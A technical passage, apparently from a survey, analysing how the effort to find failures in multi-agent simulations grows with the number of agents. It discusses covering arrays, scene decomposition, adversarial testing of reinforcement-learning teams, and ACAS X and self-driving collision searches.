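The approximation becomes more misleading for such failures as the group grows. Suppose each agent independently has a 0.1% chance of deviating dangerously. The expected share of deviant agents is 0.1% in a group of any size, so judged by the average, large groups look as safe as small ones. But if one deviant is enough to cause a failure, the chance of failure rises from 1% with ten agents to 63% with 1,000.

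A learner could also observe a random sample of the agents instead of all of them. This has a similar weakness, since a sample of ten from 100 agents leaves out any particular agent 90% of the time. To catch failures that depend on particular agents, the learner has to choose the right few to represent individually and average only over the rest.

### What parallel simulators can buy

A tester might add more computers instead of making assumptions. Barnea, Levy and Mansour (2026), in *The Horizon Threshold in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reward-Free Exploration*, studied how far this can replace learning from one run to the next. Their "agents" are parallel copies of the same problem that don't interact, so they correspond to a tester's parallel simulators. In each *phase*, every simulator runs once without using the others' results, then a central algorithm uses all the results to plan the next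 phase. The goal is to learn how the environment behaves well enough to find a near-optimal policy for any reward.

If the number of phases equals the number of steps T, about S⁶T⁶A/ε² simulators per phase are enough. With ρ phases, where ρ is less than T, the number of simulators must be at least on the order of

A^((T−1)/ρ)/ρ

for the hardest problems. In these formulas, A counts the actions of a single decision-maker. For an adversary that controls k agents, it has to be replaced by the number of joint disturbances, Aᵏ.

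The proof uses a hidden key, which is a sequence of actions with one correct action at each step. Any other action sends the run permanently to a dead end, and the reward comes only at the end of the key. With m simulators, each phase can uncover about log m / log A more steps of the key, because trying every sequence of k actions takes A^k simulators.

The table shows how many simulators it takes to try every possibility when a failure requires exactly the right joint disturbance at each of 50 steps. These numbers are calculated assuming three speed commands per vehicle.

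| Phases | 1 controlled vehicle | 2 controlled vehicles | 10 controlled vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 | 9 | 59,049 |
| 25 | 9 | 81 | 3.5 billion |
| 10 | 243 | 59,049 | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| 5 | 59,049 | 3.5 billion | 5.2 × 10⁴⁷ |

With one controlled vehicle, a tester can halve the number of phases by using nine simulators instead of three. With ten vehicles, the same reduction takes 3.5 billion simulators. Barnea and colleagues point out that the change is gradual and that their limit matters most when the number of phases is far below the number of steps. But with more agents, even a small reduction in phases requires many more simulators.

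In the first row, 59,049 parallel simulators can try every joint disturbance of ten vehicles for the next step at once, so the search finishes in 50 phases. The total number of runs is still about 3 million, and it still grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

The hidden key is a worst case. Most failures leave some room for error, and a search can often make progress without getting every step exactly right. The limit on phases doesn't apply to random sampling, because its runs don't depend on each other. If failures are rare, a thousand simulators will find the first one about a thousand times sooner than a single simulator.

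## Searching only combinations of a few agents

A tester who can't try every joint disturbance can start with those that involve only a few agents. If two braking cars are enough to cause a crash, the tester can find it without trying every combination of 50 cars. This works for failures with a low *interaction order*, w, which is the smallest number of agents that the tester must disturb together to cause the failure.

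### Counting the combinations

Suppose that each of k agents has A possible disturbances, one of which is normal behaviour. To disturb exactly j agents at one step, the tester picks the agents in one of C(k, j) ways and gives each of them one of the A − 1 unusual disturbances. The number of joint disturbances that involve at most w agents is therefore

the sum over j from 0 to w of C(k, j) × (A − 1)ʲ.

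The table gives this number for seven disturbances per agent (arithmetic).

| Agents disturbed at once | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 1 | 61 | 301 | 601 |
| At most 2 | 1,681 | 44,401 | 178,801 |
| At most 3 | 27,601 | 4.3 million | 35 million |
| At most 4 | 299,761 | 303 million | 5.1 billion |
| Any number | 282 million | 1.8 × 10⁴² | 3.2 × 10⁸⁴ |

For a fixed w, the count grows polynomially with k, roughly as kʷ. Going from 50 agents to 100 multiplies the count by about four for pairs and about eight for triples. But the count grows exponentially with w. With 50 agents, each step in the table from w = 1 to w = 4 multiplies it by between 70 and 150. At a thousand runs a second, trying every pair takes 44 seconds, every triple 71 minutes, and every group of four 3.5 days.

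The tester doesn't need to know w in advance. Trying single agents first, then pairs, then triples takes barely longer than trying only the triples, because single agents and pairs make up only 1% of all these combinations. The limit also allows "and" conditions, which additive value functions can't represent. But a search that stops at triples will miss every failure that needs four agents.

These figures are for a single step. If the tester may disturb a different pair at each of 50 steps, there are still about 10²³² sequences. The number of sequences grows exponentially with the length of the run unless the tester limits the total number of disturbances. With 50 agents and 50 steps, there are about 112 million ways to make at most two disturbances in the whole run.

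### Splitting a scene into pairs

The survey by Corso and colleagues describes decomposition, or breaking a large problem into smaller ones, as a common way to handle large state and disturbance spaces. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer (2020) tried it in *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* on a simulated car turning left from a side road onto a two-lane road. The turning car must yield to one other car in the simpler scenario and four in the larger one.

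Each of the other cars has seven possible disturbances at every 0.18-second step. It can drive normally, brake or accelerate more than usual (each at two strengths), switch its turn signal, or change whether it will turn. The disturbance model gives normal driving a probability of 97.6%.

The method calculates v(s), the probability that a run now in state s will end in a crash. It then draws each disturbance x with probability

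p(x | s) × v(s′)/v(s),

where p(x | s) comes from the disturbance model, as before, and s′ is the state that x leads to. Disturbances that make a crash more likely therefore come up more often. If v were exact, every run from a state where a crash is possible would end in one, and the crashes would occur in the same proportions as under the disturbance model. This is also the ideal proposal for importance sampling.

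Dynamic programming calculates v by working backwards from the end of a run. A crash has the value 1 and a safe ending 0. The value of any other state is the average value of the states that can follow it, weighted by their probabilities. The calculation needs a value for every state, so Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer divided position and speed into 15 intervals each. With two lanes and a turn signal that is on or off, each car has 15 × 15 × 2 × 2 = 900 states. Two cars have 810,000 joint states, and five have 5.9 × 10¹⁴.

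They therefore split the five-car scene into four problems, each with the tested car and one other. Together, these have 3.24 million states, and each further car would add only another 810,000. To recombine the results, they estimated the crash probability as

α₀(s)v₀(s) + α₁(s)v₁(s) + … + α₄(s)v₄(s).

Here v₁ to v₄ come from the four pairs, and v₀ comes from a neural network trained from scratch in the full scene, in case no pair gives a good estimate. A second network outputs the weights α, which add up to 1 and depend on the state. Both networks train on runs with all five cars.

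Splitting the scene reduces the number of states, but the four other cars still have 7⁴ = 2,401 joint disturbances at each step. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer therefore let only one of them act at a time, which leaves 4 × 7 = 28. (The formula above gives 25, because it counts normal driving only once.)

They compared the failure rates over 1,000 runs with those of three other methods. The cross-entropy method is a form of importance sampling that repeatedly adjusts its proposal distribution so that new samples resemble the failures found so far.

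| Method | Two cars | Five cars |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling from the disturbance model | 0.008 | 0.0011 |
| All disturbances equally likely | 0.050 | 0.033 |
| Cross-entropy method | 0.009 | 0.0027 |
| Dynamic programming, with learned weights for five cars | 0.167 | 0.222 |

Making all disturbances equally likely also produced many crashes, but these crashes were very improbable. With five cars, the average log-likelihood of the disturbances was −7.4, compared with −0.9 for the decomposition method and −0.4 for random sampling.

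Compared with random sampling, dynamic programming raised the failure rate 21-fold with two cars and about 200-fold with five. The factor grew mostly because random sampling's failure rate was much lower in the five-car scene, while the rate for dynamic programming changed little. The traffic situation also differed between the two scenes, so the results don't isolate the effect of adding cars.

The failure rates don't account for the computation used in dynamic programming or the runs used to train the networks, and the paper gives no total for either. With five cars, random sampling needs about 909 runs per crash and the trained method needs about 4.5. If training took a million runs, the method would save runs overall only for a tester who wanted more than about 1,100 crashes.

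Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer acknowledge that letting only one car act at a time reduces the complexity of the failures they can find. Several cars can still contribute to a crash by acting at different steps, but they can't brake together for long. The strongest disturbance changes a car's speed by 0.54 metres per second in one step, so slowing one car by 5.4 metres per second takes ten steps, or 1.8 seconds. Slowing two cars by that much takes 3.6 seconds, and the tested car may have finished turning by then.

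With four other cars, the rule excludes little, because under the disturbance model two or more of them would act together at only about 0.3% of steps. With 50 cars, this would happen at about 34% of steps.

Splitting the scene into pairs could hide more failures than the one-car rule does. In the two crashes the paper illustrates, a single car misleads the tested car, either by accelerating unexpectedly or by signalling a turn and driving straight on. If a crash needs two other cars, each pair looks safe on its own. A coordination failure of ACAS X, for example, appears with three aircraft but with no pair of them. Only the network that learns from scratch could then represent the danger, and only after encountering such a crash. Solving every group of three cars instead would take six problems with 729 million states each, about 1,350 times as many states in total as the four pairs.

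### Covering many combinations in each run

Disturbing one pair at a time wastes runs if the other agents don't affect the failure, because a single run that disturbs all 50 agents tests 1,225 pairs at once. Software testers use this in *covering arrays*, lists of tests in which every combination of values for any w parameters appears at least once.

For example, four vehicles with three speed commands each have 81 joint disturbances, but nine runs are enough to cover every pair.

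| Run | Vehicle 1 | Vehicle 2 | Vehicle 3 | Vehicle 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slow | slow | slow | slow |
| 2 | slow | hold | hold | hold |
| 3 | slow | speed up | speed up | speed up |
| 4 | hold | slow | hold | speed up |
| 5 | hold | hold | speed up | slow |
| 6 | hold | speed up | slow | hold |
| 7 | speed up | slow | speed up | hold |
| 8 | speed up | hold | slow | speed up |
| 9 | speed up | speed up | hold | slow |

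For every pair of vehicles, the list includes all nine combinations of their commands. No shorter list could do this, because each run contains only one combination per pair. Practical constructions can be slightly longer. *Covering arrays from maximal sequences over finite fields* (2017) uses 10 runs for a system of this size.

The number of tests saved grows quickly with the number of parameters. For ten parameters with two values each, *Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (2026) gives an array that covers all pairs of values in six tests, whereas covering every full combination takes 1,024. The exact formula for pairs of two-valued parameters gives nine tests for 50 parameters and ten for 100.

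Sarkar and Colbourn (2016) explain in *Upper bounds on the size of covering arrays* why the number of runs needed grows only logarithmically with k. If each agent receives a random disturbance, a run gives w particular agents a particular combination of disturbances with probability 1/Aʷ. The chance that N runs all miss that combination is (1 − 1/Aʷ)ᴺ, which shrinks exponentially as N grows. The number of combinations to cover grows only as a power of k, so a number of runs proportional to log k is enough to cover them all.

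Their argument also gives a way to build the array. Pairs among 50 agents with seven disturbances each give 60,025 combinations. About 345 random runs can cover all but 48 of these, and one extra run for each of those 48 brings the total to about 390 (calculated from their formula). Trying the same pairs one at a time would take 44,401 runs. The table shows how many runs the formula guarantees will be enough, but the smallest possible arrays may be shorter.

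| Combinations covered | 10 agents | 50 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | about 230 | about 390 | about 460 |
| All triples | about 2,000 | about 3,700 | about 4,500 |
| All groups of four | about 15,000 | about 32,000 | about 39,000 |

The number of runs hardly depends on the number of agents, but it grows quickly with w. Covering every group of w agents takes at least Aʷ runs, so each increase of one in w makes the array about seven times as long or more. Large arrays can also be hard to construct. With 54 parameters, three values each and w = 6, Sarkar and Colbourn's method guarantees an array of at most 13,162 tests, but those tests must cover 18.8 billion combinations. Methods that record each combination can run out of storage.

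A tester who only wants to find a failure that depends on two agents may not need an array, because random joint disturbances hit the right combination once in 49 runs on average. But an array guarantees that the tester hasn't missed any pair.

### When the other agents matter

Both the array and random testing rely on the failure still happening when other agents are disturbed. In a covering array with seven disturbances per agent (counting no disturbance as one), about six out of seven agents behave unusually in a typical run. If two braking cars cause a crash only when ten others drive normally, the array has to cover combinations of 12 cars, which takes at least 7¹² runs, or nearly 14 billion. A tester who disturbs one pair at a time and leaves the other cars alone finds the crash within 44,401 runs.

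The interaction order of this crash is two if we count the cars that must deviate from normal driving, but 12 if we count the cars that must meet some condition for the crash to happen. Studies of software failures generally count conditions, so their figures can't be compared directly with the number of agents a tester must disturb.

Failures that unfold over several time steps cause a similar problem. Covering arrays work well for settings that stay fixed during a run, such as the weather, the road layout or the type of each vehicle. With 50 agents and 50 steps, a tester could treat each agent at each step as a separate parameter, and about 770 runs would cover every pair of these 2,500 parameters. But if a crash needs two cars to brake for four steps each, it depends on eight parameters. An array that covers every group of eight takes at least 7⁸ runs, or about 5.8 million.

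A fixed list of disturbances can't be adjusted to what the tested car does either. Whether braking at step 20 is dangerous depends on where the car is by then, which depends on the earlier disturbances. If a run ends early, it doesn't test the combinations planned for later steps. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) warn in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* that the approach may be less effective for real-time software and for programs whose behaviour depends on sequences of events.

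Testers can reduce the problem by treating a whole manoeuvre as one setting. For example, if each vehicle either drives normally or performs one of six manoeuvres at one of ten starting times, its setting has 61 possible values. Covering every pair of values for every two of 50 vehicles would then take at least 61² = 3,721 runs and at most about 30,000. The manoeuvres still couldn't respond to what the tested car does.

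*Sim-ATAV*, a framework for testing autonomous vehicles, uses covering arrays for parameters with a few possible values and a falsification search for continuous ones (*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components*, 2018). Unlike a covering array, the falsification search can use the result of one run to choose the next.

### Choosing the critical agents

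Some agents influence the outcome much more than others, so a tester can also try to identify the most influential ones and disturb only those. Zhou and Liu (2023) developed a method for this, called RTCA, in *Robustness Testing for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They tested it on teams of simulated soldiers in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge, a set of battles based on a video game. The teams had learned to cooperate through QMIX or VDN, a similar method that adds up the agents' individual values.

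The attack slightly changes what some team members observe, so that they choose actions that hurt the team. At every step, RTCA does the following:

1. It creates 400 candidates, each of which names a fixed number of agents and an action for each of them.
2. A neural network predicts how well the team would do if those agents took those actions.
3. A *differential evolution* algorithm combines candidates into new ones and keeps those with the worst predicted result for the team.
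4. For each agent in the best candidate, RTCA calculates a small change to its observations that pushes it towards the chosen action.

The neural network first has to learn from games that the team plays, but the search over candidates then needs no extra games. Eight agents form only 28 pairs, and if each agent had ten actions, there would be 2,800 combinations to check. Fifty agents would form 1,225 pairs, but Zhou and Liu did not test a team that large.

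The table shows the results for a QMIX team of eight soldiers of two types. It compares RTCA with PAAD, which also chooses actions to hurt the team but here attacked randomly selected agents. A lower reward means a more effective attack, and the highest possible is 20.

| Agents attacked at each step | Team's win rate, RTCA | Team's win rate, PAAD | Average reward, RTCA | Average reward, PAAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
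| 0 | 90% | 90% | 19.5 | 19.5 |
| 1 | 32% | 65% | 16.4 | 18.2 |
| 2 | 0% | 10% | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 10.3 | 10.6 |
| 6 | 0% | 0% | 9.1 | 8.4 |
| 8 | 0% | 0% | 9.1 | 8.3 |

Choosing the right agent made a large difference when RTCA could attack only one. The advantage shrank with two and had disappeared by six, where PAAD reduced the reward more than RTCA did. With eight, every agent is under attack, so selection no longer matters. Each win rate comes from only 32 games, so its standard error can be almost nine percentage points.

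Choosing which agent to attack also matters less when agents have the same role. With one agent attacked, a QMIX team of eight identical soldiers won 84% of its games under RTCA and 77% under PAAD. The order reversed for a VDN team in the same battle, which won 68% under RTCA and 87% under PAAD.

A small search was nearly as effective as a large one. When the search against the mixed QMIX team used 10 candidates instead of 400, the team's win rate with one agent attacked rose from 32% to 39%, and the computing time fell from 78 seconds to 31. Attacking two agents instead of one barely changed the computing time.

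Zhou and Liu also tested ATLA, an adversary that had trained by attacking all the agents at once. It was about as weak as random noise, and the mixed QMIX team still won more than 80% of the time whether ATLA attacked one agent or two. They attribute this weakness to the joint observation space, which grows exponentially with the number of agents. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training the adversary on teams of different sizes.

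RTCA can pick different agents at every step, so it may attack most of the team over a whole game. These results therefore don't show that attacking one or two agents is enough to make the team lose. Corso, Lee and Kochenderfer's rule similarly limits how many cars act at once, but not how many take part in a crash.

### Do failures usually involve only a few agents?

The best evidence that failures depend on only a few interacting conditions comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo counted how many conditions had to hold at once to trigger a failure. For example, the number is two if a microwave oven fails only when the power is on high and the timer is at 20 minutes. They analysed 329 error reports from a large data management system at NASA and compared them with earlier studies of other software. No failure in any of these studies needed more than six conditions.

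One of the earlier studies covered 15 years of medical device recalls in the United States. Of the 109 recalls with enough information, 97% involved faults that tests of all pairs would have detected, and the most complex needed four conditions. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70% of the documented failures needed only one or two conditions.

These findings are the basis of what the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls the *interaction rule*. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, updated in 2024, recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors, but notes that this doesn't guarantee finding every defect. *Two-stage algorithms for covering array construction* (2016) cites detection rates of 70% for tests of all pairs, 90% for triples and 100% for groups of six in the systems studied. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation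 Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) still describes failures as typically involving one or two parameters and generally fewer than six.

Failure records probably understate how common faults that need many conditions are, because those faults cause failures less often. Suppose a program has one fault that needs two conditions and another that needs eight, and that each condition holds independently in 10% of uses. After a million uses, the first fault will have caused about 10,000 failures, but there is only a 1% chance that the second will have caused any. Complex failures are also harder to diagnose. In the medical device study, 233 of the 342 recalls lacked enough information to count the conditions. *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures*, another NIST page, calls the evidence "certainly not conclusive".

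There is some evidence against this concern. If complex faults survived testing and appeared only later, failures in released products should need more conditions than failures during development. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo found the opposite, although they had data on only a few systems.

The rule may not carry over to interacting agents. In *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing*, Kacker and Kuhn explain the pattern with a model based on the branch conditions in program code and the combinations testing has already covered. In traffic, the interaction order can depend on physical space instead, as with the car that crashes only when others box it in. Redundancy can raise the order much further, to 11 for a majority vote among 21 agents.

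There is less evidence from simulations with many agents. In *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems*, Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) studied simulations in which language models played the participants in an economy (ten agents), a financial market (ten) and a social network (20). They examined runs that ended in an extreme event, such as a sudden jump in market volatility, and estimated how much each action had contributed to it.

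Tang and colleagues used the *Shapley value*, a method from game theory for dividing a result among the participants. It measures how much the risk changes when one action is added to a set of other actions, averaged over all possible sets. To find the risk for each set, they replaced the actions outside it with safe ones and ran the simulation again. An exact calculation would need 2ᴹ sets for M actions, so they estimated the values by random sampling.

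They conclude that a small subset of agents typically drives extreme events, but their measure of concentration, the Gini coefficient, supports this less strongly than the wording suggests. With ten agents, the coefficient is 0.9 if one agent is responsible for everything and 0 if all contribute equally. In the economy and the market, the averages ranged from 0.43 to 0.61, the same as if four to six of the ten agents shared all the influence equally. In the social network, the averages of 0.33 to 0.40 correspond to about 12 or 13 of the 20 agents sharing it equally.

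The risk was more concentrated in individual actions, at least in the market. Replacing the ten most harmful of roughly 270 actions with safe ones reduced the risk by 51–78%, depending on the language model. In the social network, the reduction was only 9–40%.

Even if Shapley values were strongly concentrated on a few agents, they would not show how many agents must act together to cause a failure. If an event happens only when two agents act together, each gets a Shapley value of one half. The values are the same if each agent independently adds half of the risk. A tester who disturbs one agent at a time would find half of the risk in each test if the agents contribute independently, but none if they must act together.

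A tester can estimate w more directly from a failing run by returning one agent at a time to normal behaviour and repeating the run with the same random seed. If the failure still occurs, the agent stays normal; otherwise, the tester restores its disturbances. With 50 disturbed agents, this takes 50 runs and leaves a group that still causes the failure. The size of this group is an upper limit on w, because a smaller group might also cause the failure. Repeating this for many failures would show how w varies in the tested system, but only among failures the original search found.

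## What experiments with a few agents can show about growth

A tester could find out how search effort grows with the number of agents by measuring it with two agents, then three, then four, and plotting the results. Published studies rarely do this. Most compare search methods on a fixed scenario, and the few that change the number of agents usually change something else at the same time.

### What a measurement of growth needs

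An experiment should vary either the number of agents the search controls, k, or the total number of agents, n, but not both at once. To measure the effect of k, a tester keeps the same agents in every run and lets the search control more of them, as Guo and colleagues did with 30 aircraft. To measure the effect of n, the tester adds agents that behave as the disturbance model predicts and lets the search control only the original k agents.

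The scenario and the definition of failure have to stay the same too, because either can matter more than the number of agents. In one experiment, Lee and colleagues looked for two-aircraft encounters that end in a near mid-air collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS, the system it was due to replace. Only 10 of 2,700 starting positions produced one (0.4%), although each search had 3,000 runs. When any near mid-air collision counted, 18% of starting positions produced one with 2,000 runs. The stricter definition went with a success rate almost 50 times lower, and no aircraft had been added. (The two experiments also used different prototypes of ACAS X.)

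Measurements of search effort should include training runs and searches that find nothing. Suppose ten searches have a limit of 1,000 runs each. Six find a failure, after 2,400 runs in total, and the other four reach the limit. The successful searches took 400 runs on average, but this leaves out the 4,000 runs in the unsuccessful searches. Statisticians call those four searches *censored*, because we know only that the first failure would take more than 1,000 runs. If every run has the same chance of finding a failure, the right estimate of the average number of runs needed to find one is total runs divided by failures found, or 6,400/6 ≈ 1,067.

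Leaving out the censored searches can hide exponential growth. If the true average rises to 10,000 runs, about one search in ten still succeeds within the limit, and those searches take about 490 runs on average. The average for successful searches stays below 500 however hard the problem becomes, so a steep curve seems to level off. If no search succeeds, the tester can only conclude, with 95% confidence, that the true average is more than a third of the number of runs made.

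Dividing the number of runs by the number of failures found is less reliable for a search that learns, because its chance of finding a failure changes from run to run. A more informative measure for such searches is the share that find a failure within 100 runs, 1,000 runs and so on.

### Two curves that agree from two agents to five

Even a careful experiment can't show whether the number of runs needed to find a failure grows exponentially or polynomially if it covers too few agents. Suppose that the first failure takes 4,000 runs on average with two agents and 32,000 with five. If n is the number of agents, the exponential formula 2ⁿ and the polynomial formula 4(n/2)^2.27 both fit these results, in thousands of runs.

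| Agents | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2ⁿ | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| 4(n/2)^2.27 | 4 | 10 | 19 | 32 | 154 | about 740 |

The two formulas differ by at most about 25% for two to five agents, but by a factor of 1,400 for 20 agents. At a thousand runs a second, a search with 20 agents would take 12 minutes according to one formula and 12 days according to the other.

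Measuring three and four agents as well helps only if the averages are precise. In random testing, the standard deviation of the time to first failure is about as large as its mean, so the average of m searches has a relative standard error of about 1/√m. A tester who fits both formulas to the averages for two, three, four and five agents needs about 250 searches at each size for the better fit to be the correct formula 95% of the time. If growth is exponential, those 1,000 searches take about 15 million runs.

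With three searches at each size, the tester would be right about 57% of the time, little better than a coin toss. *From Conflicts to Collisions* (2026), a study of collision searches for self-driving software, repeats each search three times. It compares search methods by the number of search steps until the first collision, which is the right quantity to measure. Three repeats can reveal a large difference between methods. But if search times vary as they do in random testing, the 95% confidence interval for the average of three searches extends from about 0.4 to 4.9 times the measured value.

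Testing a wider range of group sizes helps more than repeating searches at the same sizes. With ten agents, the two formulas differ by a factor of almost seven, so about 35 searches at each of two, five and ten agents would be enough to distinguish them. But each search with ten agents could take a million runs, which may explain why testers stop at small groups.

### Two and three aircraft

In the well-documented ACAS X study, Lee and colleagues used the same method to search for failures with two aircraft and with three. They ran 100 tree searches for each number of aircraft, every one from its own starting position.

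| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting positions | Drawn from a statistical model of US air traffic | Evenly spaced on a circle, all heading for its centre |
| Runs per search | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Searches that found a near mid-air collision | 18 of 100 | 25 of 100 |

The difference of seven percentage points is about 1.2 standard errors. If the true success rates were equal, a difference at least this large would appear in about 23% of such experiments. A tester would need about 540 starting positions of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size.

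A larger sample would still not isolate the effect of the third aircraft, because the three-aircraft encounters were also set up differently. All three aircraft headed for the same point, which they would reach after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened. Their altitudes, speeds and vertical rates came from uniform distributions instead of the traffic model. Some two-aircraft collisions involved unusually fast turns, but no three-aircraft collision did, and Lee and colleagues attribute this to how they set up the three-aircraft encounters.

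The halved budget makes the comparison harder to interpret. Dividing all the runs by the number of successful searches gives at most 11,111 runs per success with two aircraft and 4,000 with three. These are upper limits because searches continued after their first collision. The calculation also assumes that all starting positions are equally difficult, though a collision may be impossible from some of them. Under that assumption, finding a failure took almost three times as many runs with two aircraft as with three.

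Counting pairs fits the result surprisingly well. If a search of 2,000 runs finds a collision for one pair 18% of the time, a search of 1,000 runs should find one about 9% of the time. Three independent pairs would then produce a collision in about 26% of searches, close to the 25% observed. This could easily be a coincidence, since the starting positions differ and a single search has to cover all three pairs at once.

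A tester could run a cleaner test in the simulator by turning each three-aircraft encounter into three two-aircraft encounters, leaving out a different aircraft each time and keeping the speeds, altitudes and angles the same. To separate k from n, the tester could keep the third aircraft but draw its pilot's commands from a random seed that the search doesn't choose.

### A failure that needs three aircraft

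Some of the three-aircraft collisions can't happen with only two aircraft. The collision avoidance systems exchange messages in pairs to settle which aircraft climbs and which descends.

Three aircraft form three pairs, so there are 2³ = 8 ways to choose which aircraft in each pair climbs and which descends. Six of them put the aircraft in a consistent order. The top aircraft gets two messages to climb, the bottom one gets two messages to descend, and the middle one gets one of each. The middle aircraft then stays level while the others pass above and below it.

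The other two ways form a circle, such as A above B, B above C, and C above A. Every aircraft receives one message to climb and one to descend. In the encounter that Lee and colleagues describe, all three pilots were told to follow the same climb rate. The aircraft kept closing horizontally without gaining vertical separation, and a near mid-air collision occurred 38 seconds into the encounter. Lee and colleagues call the problem very rare but important. The developers of ACAS X already knew about it, and both the ACAS X and TCAS teams were working on it.

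Searches with two aircraft provide no information about this failure, no matter how many a tester runs, because it occurs only when three aircraft are present. It may not require all three pilots to do something unusual, so its interaction order could be lower than three. Lee and colleagues did not measure that order.

The collision has a probability density of 5.8 × 10⁻⁷, and one of the two-aircraft collisions has a density of 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸. The two densities can't be compared directly to tell which collision is more likely, because they cover different numbers of random commands and therefore have different units.

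In another three-aircraft encounter, one aircraft had to avoid a second one below it while a third closed in from above. The search also found the same problems as with two aircraft, such as pilots who first manoeuvre against an instruction, and the third aircraft typically made them worse. The paper doesn't report how many of the 25 successful searches found each kind of failure, so we can't separate the failures that need three aircraft from those in which the third aircraft only gave some pair another chance to collide.

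### Tree search and random sampling in equal time

Lee and colleagues compared tree search with random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods equal time. Tree search found collisions in some of the encounters, while random sampling found none.

This is strong evidence that tree search was faster, but it doesn't measure how much faster. All the random searches stopped before finding a failure, so they give only a lower bound on how long random sampling takes to find one.

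The study includes no such comparison with three aircraft, so it doesn't show whether the advantage grows or shrinks with the number of aircraft. It could shrink, because each new seed redraws every pilot's command at once.

### One pedestrian and two

The crosswalk study by Koren and colleagues comes closest to measuring how the computation needed for a search changes with k. It reports the number of calls to the simulator's step function in two scenarios with one pedestrian and a third with two. For tree search, the reported figure is the number of calls needed to find a collision, averaged over 100 searches and then multiplied by 100. The table divides this figure by 100 to give the average per search.

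| Pedestrians and starting positions | Tree search, calls to find a collision | Reinforcement learning, calls in training |
|---|---|---|
| One, 2 metres from the middle of the car's lane | 4.91 million | 800,000 |
| One, 4 metres from the middle of the lane | 18,500 | 800,000 |
| Two, one at 2 metres and one at 5 metres on the other side | 16.1 million | 1 million |

The first and last rows differ only in the added pedestrian. Tree search needed 3.3 times as many calls with two pedestrians as with one, and reinforcement learning needed 1.25 times as many. The figures for reinforcement learning have only one significant digit, so the true ratio could be between 1.1 and 2.

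Two measurements are too few to determine how the cost of tree search grows with the number of pedestrians, because an exponential curve and a power law both fit them exactly. If each added pedestrian multiplied the cost by 3.3, the cost with ten pedestrians would be about 44,000 times the cost with one. If the cost instead grew as a power of the number of pedestrians, it would be about 52 times as high.

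The starting position had a much larger effect than the second pedestrian. Moving a single pedestrian back by two metres reduced the work of the tree search by a factor of 265, because a pedestrian who starts there and keeps walking will collide with the car. Adding a second pedestrian could therefore reduce or increase the work, depending on where that pedestrian starts. To average out this effect, a tester would have to draw many starting positions at random for each value of k.

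The collision in the two-pedestrian scenario also involved only one pedestrian, the one who started farther away. The other mainly had to avoid making the whole sequence less probable. Reinforcement learning achieved this by having that pedestrian turn slightly and then hold course. Tree search made the same pedestrian accelerate sharply for no benefit, which Koren and colleagues attribute to the single seed that sets both pedestrians' movements. The experiment therefore shows how much searching is added by an extra agent that is largely irrelevant to the failure, rather than how much is needed to find a failure that requires two agents.

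Koren and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the calls that tree search did. That holds for two of the three scenarios, and only because the tree search count is multiplied by 100. For a single search, tree search needed about 6 times as many calls as reinforcement learning in the first scenario and 16 times as many in the scenario with two pedestrians, but in the second scenario reinforcement learning needed 43 times as many calls as tree search. The two counts also measure different things, since tree search is counted only up to the first collision and reinforcement learning until its solution settles.

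### Cars with a few adversaries

Studies of road traffic often report the rate at which trained adversaries cause failures, rather than how long they took to learn. Wachi (2019), in *Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, trained one or three adversaries against an agent that moves towards a goal in a simple two-dimensional world, and one or two against a car in a driving simulator. The tested agent followed fixed rules. The adversaries lost reward if they collided or failed to pursue goals of their own, which kept them from simply ramming it. The table shows how often the tested agent failed in 1,000 runs.

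| Setting | Other agents | Failures with well-behaved agents | Failures with trained adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple world | 1 | 2.4% | 95.6% |
| Simple world | 3 | 5.2% | 99.2% |
| Driving simulator | 1 | 3.4% | 78.1% |
| Driving simulator | 2 | 5.2% | 84.5% |

The adversaries were so effective that any effect of their number would be hard to detect in the results, particularly in the simple world. The paper's learning curve covers only one adversary, so it can't show whether three take longer to train.

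The column for well-behaved agents is more informative about growth. If every other agent added the same independent risk, going from one other agent to two would roughly double the failure rate, and going from one to three would roughly triple it. The actual increases were smaller, at 1.5-fold and 2.2-fold. Extra agents still made failures easier to find. In the simple world, random testing would have needed about 42 runs on average to find a failure with one other agent, and about 19 with three.

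Wachi's method also needs more extra runs as the number of adversaries grows. To reward only the agents responsible for a failure, it repeats each failing run with one adversary at a time, then with pairs, and so on. With three adversaries and groups of up to two, a failure can require six extra runs. By the same count, 30 adversaries would require up to 465, or 4,525 if groups of three are included. Wachi recommends limiting the size of the groups because he assumes that traffic accidents result from interactions among a small number of cars, but he did not test this assumption.

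In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) tested a self-driving car among five others on a motorway. They used the cross-entropy method to learn a proposal distribution for importance sampling. They counted a run as dangerous if the *time to collision*, the time until two vehicles would hit each other on their current courses, fell below a threshold. The learned proposal produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous runs as plain sampling.

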